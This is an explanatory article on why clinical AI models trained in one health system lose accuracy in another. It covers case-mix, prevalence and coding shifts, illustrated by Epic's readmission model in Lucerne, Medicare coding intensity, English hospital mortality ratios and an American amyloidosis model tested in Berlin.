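# Clinical AI models trained in one health system and used in another: what changes, how much it matters and how it is detected

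## What changes when a clinical model moves to another health system?

A clinical AI model uses recorded information about a patient to estimate something, such as a likely diagnosis or the risk of dying within a month. Developers usually train these models on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hospitals and health services keep on their patients. The health system that supplied the training records is the source system, and another that wants to use the model is the target system. The two systems may have different patients, treat the same illness differently, or record different information about it. Any of these differences can make the model's predictions wrong in the target system.

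In autumn 2019, the Cantonal Hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, became the first hospital in a German-speaking country to install the EHR software of Epic Systems, an American company. Epic also supplies a model, fitted to more than 275,000 admissions at 26 American hospitals, that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The hospital intended to use the model routinely, and Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) first tested it on local patients in *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*.

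The team had to adapt the model's inputs before using it in Lucerne. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, 27 in this case, and converts the sum into a probability. Its diagnosis inputs used the American version of ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, so the team mapped them to the German version used in Swiss hospitals. A pharmacist rebuilt the model's drug groups to fit Swiss classifications, and a laboratory analyst matched its blood tests to the local laboratory system. The team dropped one input, orders to restrain a patient, because the hospital had used no restraints during the study period. Unplanned readmissions were also much less common in Lucerne, affecting 4 to 5% of patients, compared with 16.9% in the American hospitals.

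### What the record holds, and how a model learns from it

An EHR holds laboratory results, vital signs, drugs given, images, written notes, and codes for diagnoses and procedures, nearly all of it time-stamped. Staff record this data mainly to manage the care of individual patients (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018, *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*), and hardly any of it is recorded for use in models. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* adds billing and scheduling to the purposes that shaped EHR systems.

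A clinical code is a standard label for a diagnosis, drug, test or procedure. The American version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 codes for diagnoses alone. Typically a doctor first writes the diagnosis in ordinary words. A coder, who may never have met the patient, then reads the notes and picks the codes, which are used for statistics and reimbursement. In England the codes determine what the hospital earns. White and Jawad (2020), in *Clinical Coding Audit*, explain that coders there may not code a diagnosis that the doctor has marked as "likely" or "possible". *A qualitative study of DRG coding practice in hospitals* describes a Thai hospital where a ward nurse did the coding in her free time, for no extra pay. Coding practice means the rules, habits and incentives that determine which codes a patient gets.

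A code model takes a patient's codes as input, often in the order they arrived. It first replaces each code with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. These numbers start out arbitrary. During training, the developer hides some codes or cuts the history short, and the model predicts what is missing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Codes that appear alongside similar codes end up with similar embeddings. For example, the embedding for type 2 diabetes will probably be close to the one for metformin, a common diabetes drug.

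The model then combines the patient's whole history into one embedding. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes an older design, the recurrent neural network, which does this one encounter at a time. The network keeps a running summary h and, at encounter t, computes a new summary from the new data x(t) and the old summary: h(t) = Ψ(x(t), h(t−1)), where Ψ is a function learned in training. A last layer turns the final summary into a risk. Many newer models use transformers, which process the entire history together, but they also turn it into a list of numbers and compute the prediction from that.

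A clinical language model learns from text in much the same way. It is trained to predict hidden or upcoming words, usually in a very large general collection first and then in clinical notes, and developers may then train it further on a particular task. If doctors at the source hospital tend to write "family meeting held" shortly before a patient dies, the model will learn to associate that phrase with death as readily as it does kidney failure.

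Both sorts of model therefore use anything in the source records that improves their predictions, whether it comes from the patient's body or the hospital's routine. For example, one of the Epic model's 27 inputs is whether anybody tested the patient's phosphate in the past three days, but the test result is not an input. Knowing that the test was ordered presumably helps because American doctors order it for patients who worry them, so its usefulness in Lucerne would depend on how far doctors there do the same.

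### Two ways of being right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, also called the c-statistic, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. If a readmission model has an AUC of 0.70, and we randomly pick one patient who was readmitted and one who was not, there is a 70% chance that the readmitted patient has the higher score.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them will have the outcome.

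A model can rank patients well and still predict their risks badly. Doubling every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUC. If a model kept predicting an average risk of 17% in a hospital where 5% of patients return, it would overstate the risk more than threefold, even if it ranked every patient correctly. This matters a lot if the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk above 15%, but hardly at all if it sends one to the twenty patients with the highest scores.

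External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that did not supply its training data, as the Lucerne team did. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also count tests on later patients at the original hospital as external validation in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), but the change of place is what matters when a model moves between health systems.

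### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs of a model (age, codes, test results) and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the risk for a patient with those inputs. Multiplied together they describe the data completely:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

A risk model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given patient data X. The effect of moving the model to another health system depends on whether the distribution of patient data, P(X), differs there, whether P(Y|X) differs, or both.

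In a case-mix shift, which machine-learning papers call covariate shift, the distribution of patient characteristics, P(X), changes, but the risk given those characteristics, P(Y|X), does not. Suppose the target hospital treats many more people over 80. An 85-year-old there has the same risk as an identical 85-year-old in the source system, so a model that estimated this risk correctly will still do so. This is the mildest case, but it can still cause errors if the source system had too few very old patients for the model to estimate their risk well. The AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk, as Van Calster and colleagues point out.

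In a prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. This is a natural assumption in diagnosis, where the disease produces the findings. Suppose a finding is present in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, a patient with the finding has a 67% probability of having it. If only 5% have the disease, that probability falls to 30%. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, and a model that still predicts 67% is badly calibrated. The change is predictable, however, and *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers (2021)* notes that Bayes' rule is enough to correct the predicted probabilities without building a new model. The correction requires knowing the new prevalence and being confident that nothing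 else has changed.

The third possibility is a changed relationship, also called concept shift, in which the same input implies a different risk in the target system even after accounting for a new base rate. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts (2026)* gives two reasons why this happens between medical centres, in the context of cancer recurrence. Standards of care may differ, so that patients who start out alike have different outcomes. Patients may also differ in something that affects the outcome but is missing from the data, such as a genetic alteration in the tumour. A changed relationship is the worst of the three for a model, because the relationship it learned no longer holds and no general formula can correct for the change.

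Any of these changes could explain Lucerne's low readmission rate, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which one does. Lucerne's patients may have been healthier on average, with the same risk as Americans in similar health. Readmission may have been rarer for all kinds of patients. Or care after discharge may have been better in Switzerland for some groups of patients and no different for others.

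### The recording layer

A model's input, X, is a record of the patient's condition, though the account so far has treated it as the condition itself. The record also depends on how it was made, from the choice of tests to coding practice.

Write x for the patient's actual condition and x* for the record. Many conditions can hide behind one record: a single code for heart failure may cover a woman who gets breathless on the stairs and a man who cannot lie flat. The risk that goes with the record is therefore an average over the conditions that might lie behind it,

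P(Y|x*) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x|x*)

where Σ means adding up over every possible condition x. The first factor, P(Y|x), is the biology, or more exactly the biology together with the treatment that patients in condition x usually get. The second, P(x|x*), is the chance that a patient with this record is really in that condition. It serves as the weight in the average.

The formula holds only if the record gives no further information about the outcome once the condition is known. This assumption can fail because recording affects the outcome, as when a diagnosis code enrols a patient in a follow-up programme that keeps them out of hospital. It can also fail when staff measure more carefully in patients in whom they already suspect the outcome, a form of what *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) calls differential measurement error.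 The outcome can also cause a test to be missing, as when a patient dies before anyone can draw blood.

Where the condition holds, the formula explains how a model can go wrong in a new country even though human bodies work the same way there. The model has learned P(Y|x*), the left-hand side. The biology on the right may be identical in both systems, but the weights, P(x|x*), can differ. By Bayes' rule, P(x|x*) is proportional to P(x*|x) P(x), so the weights depend on how staff record each medical condition and how common it is locally.

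Health systems can record the same disease differently. If one system enters a code for every suspected case and another only for confirmed cases, the code indicates a different risk in each. The meaning of missing data can also vary. The Epic model treats a missing blood result as normal, which is reasonable where doctors skip tests they expect to be normal, but less so where a test is missing because the laboratory was closed. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) distinguishes between intensive care patients' physiology, which may mean much the same thing everywhere, and the timing and frequency of measurements, which depend partly on the local environment. Jeanselme and colleagues use the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in when and what staff record while the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

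Van Calster and colleagues warn that more careful measurement in the target system can make predictions worse. A model trained on self-reported weight is fitted to how unreliable those reports are, so it will give too little influence to readings from an accurate scale.

Health systems also differ in how they define and record outcomes. Epic's developers took their definition of an unplanned readmission from an American government measure that sorts cases by diagnosis and procedure. The Lucerne team counted unscheduled returns to the same hospital that needed treatment within 12 hours. These different definitions may explain some of the gap between 16.9% and 5%. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in Utrecht, where the team considered adopting a warning score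 built on records from a Boston hospital. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared in 31.9% of intensive-care stays in the Boston data and 14.2% in Utrecht. But the Boston figure relied on diagnosis codes and the Utrecht figure on a daily clinical assessment. The Utrecht team suspected that the codes overstated the true number, so the apparent difference in prevalence may partly reflect how cases were recorded.

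The weights also depend on case mix, which can cause problems even when recording is identical. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of two hospitals where 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of other patients die within 30 days. Both hospitals use the same warning flag, which correctly classifies 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without. The only difference is that 30% of patients have sepsis in the first hospital and 70% in the second. For every 100 patients, the flag picks out 27 with sepsis and 7 without in the first hospital, and 63 with sepsis and 3 without in the second. Flagged patients are therefore more likely to have sepsis in the second hospital, so the same flag indicates a higher risk of death there, with 77.3% of flagged patients dying compared with 67.6% in the first.

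Anyone who could observe the patients' true condition would call this a case-mix shift. An analyst with only the records would see the same input go with a different risk and call it a changed relationship. Shahin and colleagues prove that the records alone cannot show which description is right. They construct a second pair of hospitals in which the flag perfectly indicates the patient's state and the care differs, and this pair produces exactly the same figures for flags and deaths as the first pair. Collecting more of the same data would measure the gap more precisely but would not rule out either explanation. When a model's accuracy falls between two countries, further evidence is therefore needed to determine how much of the fall comes from differences in patients, recording and medical care.

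## How do coding rules and payment change what a code means?

Many countries use their own version of ICD-10. The American version has separate heart failure codes for hearts that pump weakly and hearts that fill poorly, and it also distinguishes long-standing heart failure from heart failure that has suddenly got worse. The German version lacks several of these codes. If an American model relies on the missing codes, they will never appear in a German patient's record, even when the patient has the condition they describe.

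Muratovic-Colic, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification*, had to translate the 946 different German codes in a Berlin clinic's records into American ones. They found exact counterparts for 721 (76%), matched another 119 on their first three characters, which give the general disease category, and matched the remaining 106 by hand. Some detail was lost in translation. For example, the German code for a *Pseudomonas* infection resistant to several antibiotics became the American code for a bacterial infection of unspecified site.

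### Which diagnosis comes first, and how many follow

Hospital records usually identify one diagnosis as the main condition, but countries define that term differently. *Coding mechanisms for main condition in ICD-11* gives the example of a patient who arrives with upper abdominal pain and turns out to have had a heart attack. Three days later the patient has a stroke and stays for another month. The main condition could be the pain that brought the patient in, the heart attack that doctors found, or the stroke that accounted for most of the stay.

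In the international survey reported in *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features*, 14 of 26 countries defined the main diagnosis as the reason for admission. Nine defined it as the condition that prolonged the stay or consumed the most resources, which is also the Canadian definition given in *ACSC Indicator*. Respondents from the Netherlands disagreed with each other about their national rule, as did those from Sweden. Under the first definition, a main diagnosis of stroke means the patient was admitted with a stroke, but under the second it may also mean the patient had a stroke on the ward while recovering from something else. Those two patients probably have different chances of survival, and a model given only the main diagnosis cannot tell them apart.

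The number of diagnoses that can be recorded for each hospital stay also varies. Of the 22 countries in the survey that gave a figure, five allow at most 15 and six set no limit. England's official hospital mortality index uses up to 19 secondary diagnoses. Statisticians call the number of secondary diagnoses recorded the depth of coding. NHS Digital's *SHMI depth of coding contextual indicators* (2026) warns that a high average depth may come from patients with more illnesses or from more thorough coding.

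Coders also leave out many conditions, some far more often than others. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compares hospital codes with a review of the patients' charts. Coders had recorded 96.2% of previous organ transplants but only 0.9% of peptic ulcers, with a median of 53.2% across all the risk factors. In those hospitals, the absence of a code was therefore good evidence that a patient had not had a transplant, but almost no evidence that they had not had a peptic ulcer.

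### Codes that pay

Payment gives hospitals and insurers a reason to enter some codes more diligently than others. The clearest measurements come from Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a set amount per member, regardless of the services used. That amount is higher for members with higher risk scores, which are computed from their diagnosis codes, so an extra diagnosis can bring the insurer more money even if nobody treats it.

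The formula behind the risk score is itself a model trained in one recording system and used in another. The government fits it to claims from traditional Medicare, where diagnoses come only from the services patients receive. Medicare Advantage insurers can also add diagnoses from health questionnaires and reviews of members' medical charts, as KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* explains. The share of members with a chart-review record ranges from 27% to 86% across the large insurers compared in KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers*.

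The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, calls this extra recording "coding intensity". MedPAC (2026) estimates that the government will spend 14% ($76 billion) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. About 11 percentage points of this come from favourable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Coding intensity adds about 4 points, even after the government's existing correction, according to preliminary MedPAC figures in Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*. The industry disputes this. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, who put the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2%.

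A high risk score can mean that a member is sick or that their conditions were coded thoroughly, and the records do not show which. After adjusting for demographic differences between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare enrollees, MedPAC attributes all of the remaining excess in Medicare Advantage scores to coding rather than worse health. MedPAC (2026) lists this assumption among the limitations of its analysis. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) states that the available data often make it impossible to separate all the causes of selection and coding intensity.

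The rewards also change over time. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* describes how the government phased in a new version of the formula between 2024 and 2026, reclassifying some of the most commonly coded diagnoses to make them harder to use inappropriately. The new version reduced coding intensity most at the insurers that had coded most intensively, but MedPAC cautions that insurers may adapt to it. A model trained on an insurer's claims from before the change could therefore receive differently coded claims from the same insurer a few years later.

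Since 2004, general practices in Britain have had a payment scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, designed to reward them for keeping registers of patients with certain long-term conditions and for giving those patients recommended checks and treatment. Practices in such a scheme have a financial reason to code diabetes that they don't have for conditions outside the scheme. The targets could also discourage coding, since a patient on the register who is unlikely to meet them lowers the practice's results.

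### The same patients under two coding rules

An invented example shows how much error a coding rule alone can cause in a model's predictions. Two health systems have identical populations of 10,000 patients. In each system, 1,000 patients have a certain disease, 300 severely and 700 mildly. Each system has 240 deaths within a year: 42 among patients with severe disease, 18 among those with mild disease and 180 among the 9,000 without the disease.

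In system A, coders enter the disease for all 1,000 patients who have it. Sixty of them die, a risk of 6%, against 2% for patients without the code. A model trained there will associate the code with three times the risk. In system B, coders enter the disease only for the 300 severe cases, perhaps because only those bring the hospital extra payment, and the risk among them is 14%. The 700 mild cases are counted among the patients without the code, whose risk rises only slightly, to 2.04% (198 deaths among 9,700). Patients with the code in system B therefore have about 6.9 times the risk of those without it.

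Each model is right at home. This is what happens if the two systems swap:

| Where and for whom | Patients | Deaths predicted by the other system's model | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B, with the code | 300 | 18 | 42 |
| System B, without the code | 9,700 | 194 | 198 |
| System A, with the code | 1,000 | 140 | 60 |
| System A, without the code | 9,000 | 184 | 180 |

Suppose each system sends a nurse to every patient whose predicted risk is above 10%. With its own model, system B would send nurses to its 300 severe cases, but with A's model it would send none. System A would send none with its own model, but with B's model it would send nurses to 1,000 patients, including 700 mild cases with a true risk of less than 3%.

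In the formula for the recording layer, P(Y|x\*) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x|x\*), the two systems have the same P(Y|x) and differ only in the weights, P(x|x\*). Of the patients given the code in system A, 30% have severe disease and 70% have mild disease, so their average risk is 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 2.6% ≈ 6%. In system B, all patients given the code have severe disease, so their average risk is 14%.

The AUC does not reveal any of this. Both models rank patients with the code above patients without it, so swapping the models leaves the AUC in each system unchanged. The AUC is also nearly the same in the two systems, 0.577 in A and 0.574 in B. Multiplying all of a model's predictions by a constant, so that the predicted total of deaths matched the actual total, would not fix the error, because nearly all of it falls on the patients with the code.

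### The English dispute over hospital mortality

England had a long public argument about this kind of error, though the model was used to judge hospitals, not to guide treatment. From 2001 the company Dr Foster Intelligence published league tables of hospital standardised mortality ratios, using a method from a research unit at Imperial College London. The ratio is the number of deaths in a hospital divided by the number that a statistical model predicts for its patients, times 100. The unit fitted the model to national records. The model's inputs included age, sex, main diagnosis, whether the admission was an emergency, and the Charlson index, a score for a patient's other illnesses that depends on the secondary diagnosis codes. Many people read a ratio well above 100 as a sign of poor care.

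When a hospital leaves out secondary diagnoses, its patients look healthier than they are, so the model predicts fewer deaths and the ratio goes up. In the invented example, patients do equally well in both systems, but A's model would predict 212 deaths in system B and give it a ratio of 113, while B's model would give system A a ratio of 74.

Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) give a more extreme illustration in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*. Two hospitals each admit 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, and 1,500 die in each. One hospital records every illness correctly and gets a mortality ratio of 100. The other under-records, so the model predicts only 743 deaths there, and its ratio is 202. Comparing the unadjusted death rates would have been fair. The mistaken assumption that a risk factor, as recorded, carries the same risk in every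 hospital has become known as the constant risk fallacy.

To see whether this happened in practice, Mohammed and colleagues studied four hospitals in the West Midlands with published mortality ratios from 88 to 143. Starting from the national model's predicted risk for each patient, they tested whether any single factor was associated with more or fewer deaths at a particular hospital than the model predicted. They found no such discrepancy for sex or deprivation and only a tiny one for age, but the discrepancies for the Charlson index were larger. Each extra point on the index raised the odds of death by 7% more than the model assumed at one hospital, and by 8% less at another. Over the whole range of the index, these differences amount to odds of death 50% higher or 39% lower than the model assumed.

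Differences in coding could plausibly explain the differences in mortality ratios. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most diagnoses per admission and had the highest Charlson scores, but its patients did not appear sicker when judged by the share of emergencies, length of stay or crude death rate. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, the differences in their Charlson scores shrank, and by the third year they were no longer statistically significant.

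The emergency variable had larger discrepancies, which could arise even when every code was correct. Some hospitals admitted more people who were not very ill, a known way of meeting waiting-time targets in emergency departments. The share of emergency patients who left on the day they arrived ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. Of these patients, 4.6% died, compared with 10.7% of those who stayed longer. The patients coded as emergency admissions were therefore a less sick group in some hospitals than in others.

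Mohammed and colleagues identify vulnerable variables by asking whether a variable's value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age would not, but many inputs to a model that uses codes could. Measured values are safer. One hospital may record an unconscious patient's diagnosis as a stroke and another as a faint, but *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* points out that the patient's blood results would usually be the same in both.

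The Imperial College unit accepted that poor coding affects the ratios. In their reply, *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) argued that the important question was how large the effect is, and called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. A fair amount of evidence supports them. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, cite an analysis in which leaving comorbidity out of the model moved the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012) reports that adding interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another, made little difference to how hospitals compared.

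In the study of sepsis codes, patchy coding of other illnesses likewise had a limited effect on comparisons of hospitals' death rates, but using codes to choose the patients made the comparisons useless. When reviewers identified the sepsis patients from charts and took only the risk factors from codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates correlated at 0.91 with rates based entirely on charts. When the patients were also identified from codes, the correlation fell to 0.09.

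Over time, however, changes in coding did affect measured mortality. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of English hospital patients with a recorded comorbidity rose from 26% to 35%, which Jacques and colleagues attribute mostly to better recording. The official mortality index, calculated with one fixed model for the whole period, fell by 24%, compared with 18% when comorbidity was left out of the model. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the comorbidity codes.

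Coding at individual hospitals could change much faster than in the country as a whole. At Mid Staffordshire, the mortality ratio began falling in 2006 from a peak of 138, although the crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. In *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) attribute the first part of the fall to a rise in predicted deaths, as the average comorbidity score went from 2.8 to 4.7 within two years. They think a real change in patients is an unlikely explanation. In Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, the journalist Nigel Hawkes noticed that the hospital's ratio for broken hips had reached 19.87, which would mean its patients died at a fifth of the national rate. The trust attributed this to "substantially improved coding procedures".

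Mid Staffordshire also shows the danger of blaming everything on coding. When its high ratio first appeared, the trust put much of its effort into finding out whether poor recording was the cause. The hospital did have a coding problem, but inspectors later found bad care and unnecessary deaths as well.

There was a separate argument about Z51.5, the code for patients receiving palliative care. The mortality model allowed for a high risk of death in these patients. English hospitals applied the code to fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and to 1,800 a month by 2009. In 2008–09 the average hospital used it for 7.8% of deaths, but some used it for more than half. At Walsall, where the ratio had fallen by more than 30% in three years, the medical director told Hawkes that palliative coding accounted for a third of the fall. Some hospitals do treat more dying patients, especially where there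 is no hospice nearby, so heavy use of the code is not necessarily wrong. But CHKS (2011), a commercial rival of Dr Foster, found that rates ranged from under 2% to 39% across trusts in 2010–11, and said it was hard to know the correct level.

England's official mortality index does not adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently (NHS Digital, *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators*, 2026). Telstra Health UK, which now produces the Dr Foster ratio, removed palliative care from its own model in a 2024 redesign and replaced the Charlson index with one that covers more conditions (Barclay, 2024). Telstra found that removing the palliative code lowered the AUC of the model for every diagnosis group. The code predicts death very well, but hospitals use it too inconsistently for a fair comparison. Developers of clinical AI likewise have to choose whether to keep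 a code that improves accuracy in the original health system but depends on local coding habits.

NHS England has told hospitals to move patients who receive same-day emergency care into a different dataset by July 2025. These patients rarely die, so removing them leaves the number of deaths almost unchanged but lowers the number the model predicts. Telstra Health UK calculated that this could raise a trust's mortality ratio by 3.7 points on average, and by as much as 13.9, without any change in care. Eleven trusts could move from "within expected" to "above expected". These figures are probably near the upper limit, because the company used a broad definition of same-day care and did not refit the model.

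### An American model in Berlin

Hospitals within England share a code list and a set of national rules, but hospitals in different countries may share neither. Huda, Castaño and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning model for identifying patients at risk*, used American insurance claims to find people with wild-type transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. It mostly affects men over 60, and doctors easily mistake it for other kinds of heart failure. Drugs can now slow it, so early diagnosis is important.

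The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It has 1,872 inputs, each recording whether a patient has a particular diagnosis or type of diagnosis. It was trained on 1,071 patients with the disease and 1,071 with heart failure from other causes. It had an AUC of 0.80 in the records of a large American medical centre, which included 261 cases among nearly 40,000 patients.

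When Muratovic-Colic and colleagues tried the model at the Charité hospital in Berlin, only 640 of its 1,872 inputs appeared in the translated records. Six of its ten most important inputs, all detailed types of heart failure, had no code in the German version of ICD-10. The model cannot represent "unknown", so it counted every German patient as free of those conditions.

The disease itself also has no specific code in the German version of ICD-10. American doctors can use E85.82 for the wild-type form, while doctors in Germany commonly enter E85.8, "other amyloidosis", or sometimes E85.4, "organ-limited amyloidosis". E85.4 has the same definition in both countries, but the Berlin team could not be sure that doctors in the two countries use it for the same patients. Converting the records to a common data model, a format shared by hospitals, would not remove that doubt, because it standardises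 the codes but not doctors' reasons for choosing them.

In the larger of the model's two tests, most of the patients without the disease came from a separate study that had collected diagnoses by questionnaire. Only 54 of the model's inputs were available for both groups, and the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

The smaller test used 120 heart failure patients from the hospital's amyloidosis registry, with all 640 inputs. The AUC was 0.57 when E85.8 defined a case, 0.68 when E85.4 did and 0.71 when either did. The patient counts help explain the differences. There were 76 cases and 44 supposed non-cases with E85.4, and 96 and 24 with either code. So 20 of the 44 supposed non-cases had E85.8, which German doctors commonly use for this disease. When E85.8 defined a case, 35 of the 59 supposed non-cases had E85.4. The model may have correctly identified some of these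 patients as having the disease, which would have counted as an error.

Even the best figure, 0.71, is hard to compare with the American 0.80. It is based on only 24 non-cases, and they came from a registry of amyloidosis patients, so they may have resembled the cases more closely than ordinary heart failure patients would. The missing codes very probably hurt the model, but the test is too small to separate their effect from that of the unusual patients.

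## How do patients and care settings change what the data show?

Most collections of health records, like the Berlin amyloidosis registry, cover a selected group of patients. A university hospital gets difficult cases referred by other hospitals, while a general practice sees a lot of mild illness. An insurer has claims only for its own members. People who volunteer for research are usually healthier than average. Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model, was trained on British volunteers, and its predictions also depend on which source supplied a person's records.

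Developers often narrow the group further by requiring a minimum amount of data per patient. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics with a standard rating of their health before the procedure. Patients in class 4, who have a life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A developer who excludes patients with few results will therefore exclude mostly healthy ones.

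A short record can also mean that the patient went elsewhere for treatment. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) warns that one site's records may therefore miss critical events. Survival also affects how much data each patient contributes. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model trained on blood tests from a university hospital. Patients who lived longer had more test results and so had more influence on the training. The developers limited the number of test sequences per patient, which only partly solves the problem.

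### Correcting for a different prevalence

If a disease is simply rarer in the target system, a short calculation can correct the predictions. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The correction is:

new odds = old odds × target prevalence odds ÷ source prevalence odds

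Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of disease for a patient, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The disease affects 10% of patients in the source system (odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111) and 2% in the target system (odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204). Adjusting for the target system's prevalence gives the patient odds of 0.25 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.111 = 0.046, or a probability of about 4.4%.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of disease equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the patient's findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. Dividing the patient's old odds by the source prevalence odds gives this ratio, here 0.25 ÷ 0.111 = 2.25. Multiplying the ratio by the target prevalence odds gives the patient's new odds. Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. *Aligning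 Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correction for clinical models and notes that it works only if the original scores are meaningful probabilities.

The correction is often necessary even within one country. When a disease is rare, developers may train a model on a group in which it is artificially common. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes this as a more frequent cause of prevalence shift than real differences between populations. The American amyloidosis model was trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so its source prevalence odds were 1. About 0.65% of patients had the disease in the medical centre where its developers tested it. If the model's scores were well calibrated for the training group, a score of 80% would mean a 2.6% probability of disease in that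 centre.

### When the correction is valid

The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both systems, as do patients without it. This assumption often fails, because a clinic that sees more of a disease may also see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests found that accuracy varied with prevalence.

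The same article describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive test had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140, but only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. At a prevalence of 10%, a positive test would mean a 65% chance of disease in the first group and a 30% chance in the second. If the target system has more patients with high blood pressure and the model does not use blood pressure, adjusting for prevalence alone will leave its predictions wrong.

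The correction can also do harm when a model predicts the future. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) distinguishes models that predict causes from models that predict effects. A diagnostic model uses effects, such as chest pain, to predict the disease that caused them. If the disease becomes rarer, its effects on each patient need not change, so the correction is reasonable. A prognostic model usually uses causes, such as age and cholesterol, to predict a later effect, such as a heart attack. If the target system has fewer heart attacks because its patients are younger, the model already gives those patients lower risks. The correction would lower them again for the same reason, and a patient whose true risk was 20% might get a prediction of 4.4%.

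In theory, moving a diagnostic model to different patients should change its calibration but not its AUC, while moving a prognostic model should do the opposite. Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 external validations of models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data had no calibration figures. Real models also mix causes and effects of a disease as inputs. A diagnostic model may include age, for example, which is a cause of many diseases.

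The formula is also valid only if both systems measure prevalence in the same way. Boston's sepsis rate came from diagnosis codes, and Utrecht's came from clinical assessment. Using these rates in the formula would cut every Utrecht patient's predicted odds by about two thirds, although part of the difference between the rates may come from the codes.

### The asthma patients who seemed safe

Even if hospitals had the same patients and recorded data in the same way, their data could differ because they treat patients differently. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

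In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that it more than offset the added risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk about the case, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner.

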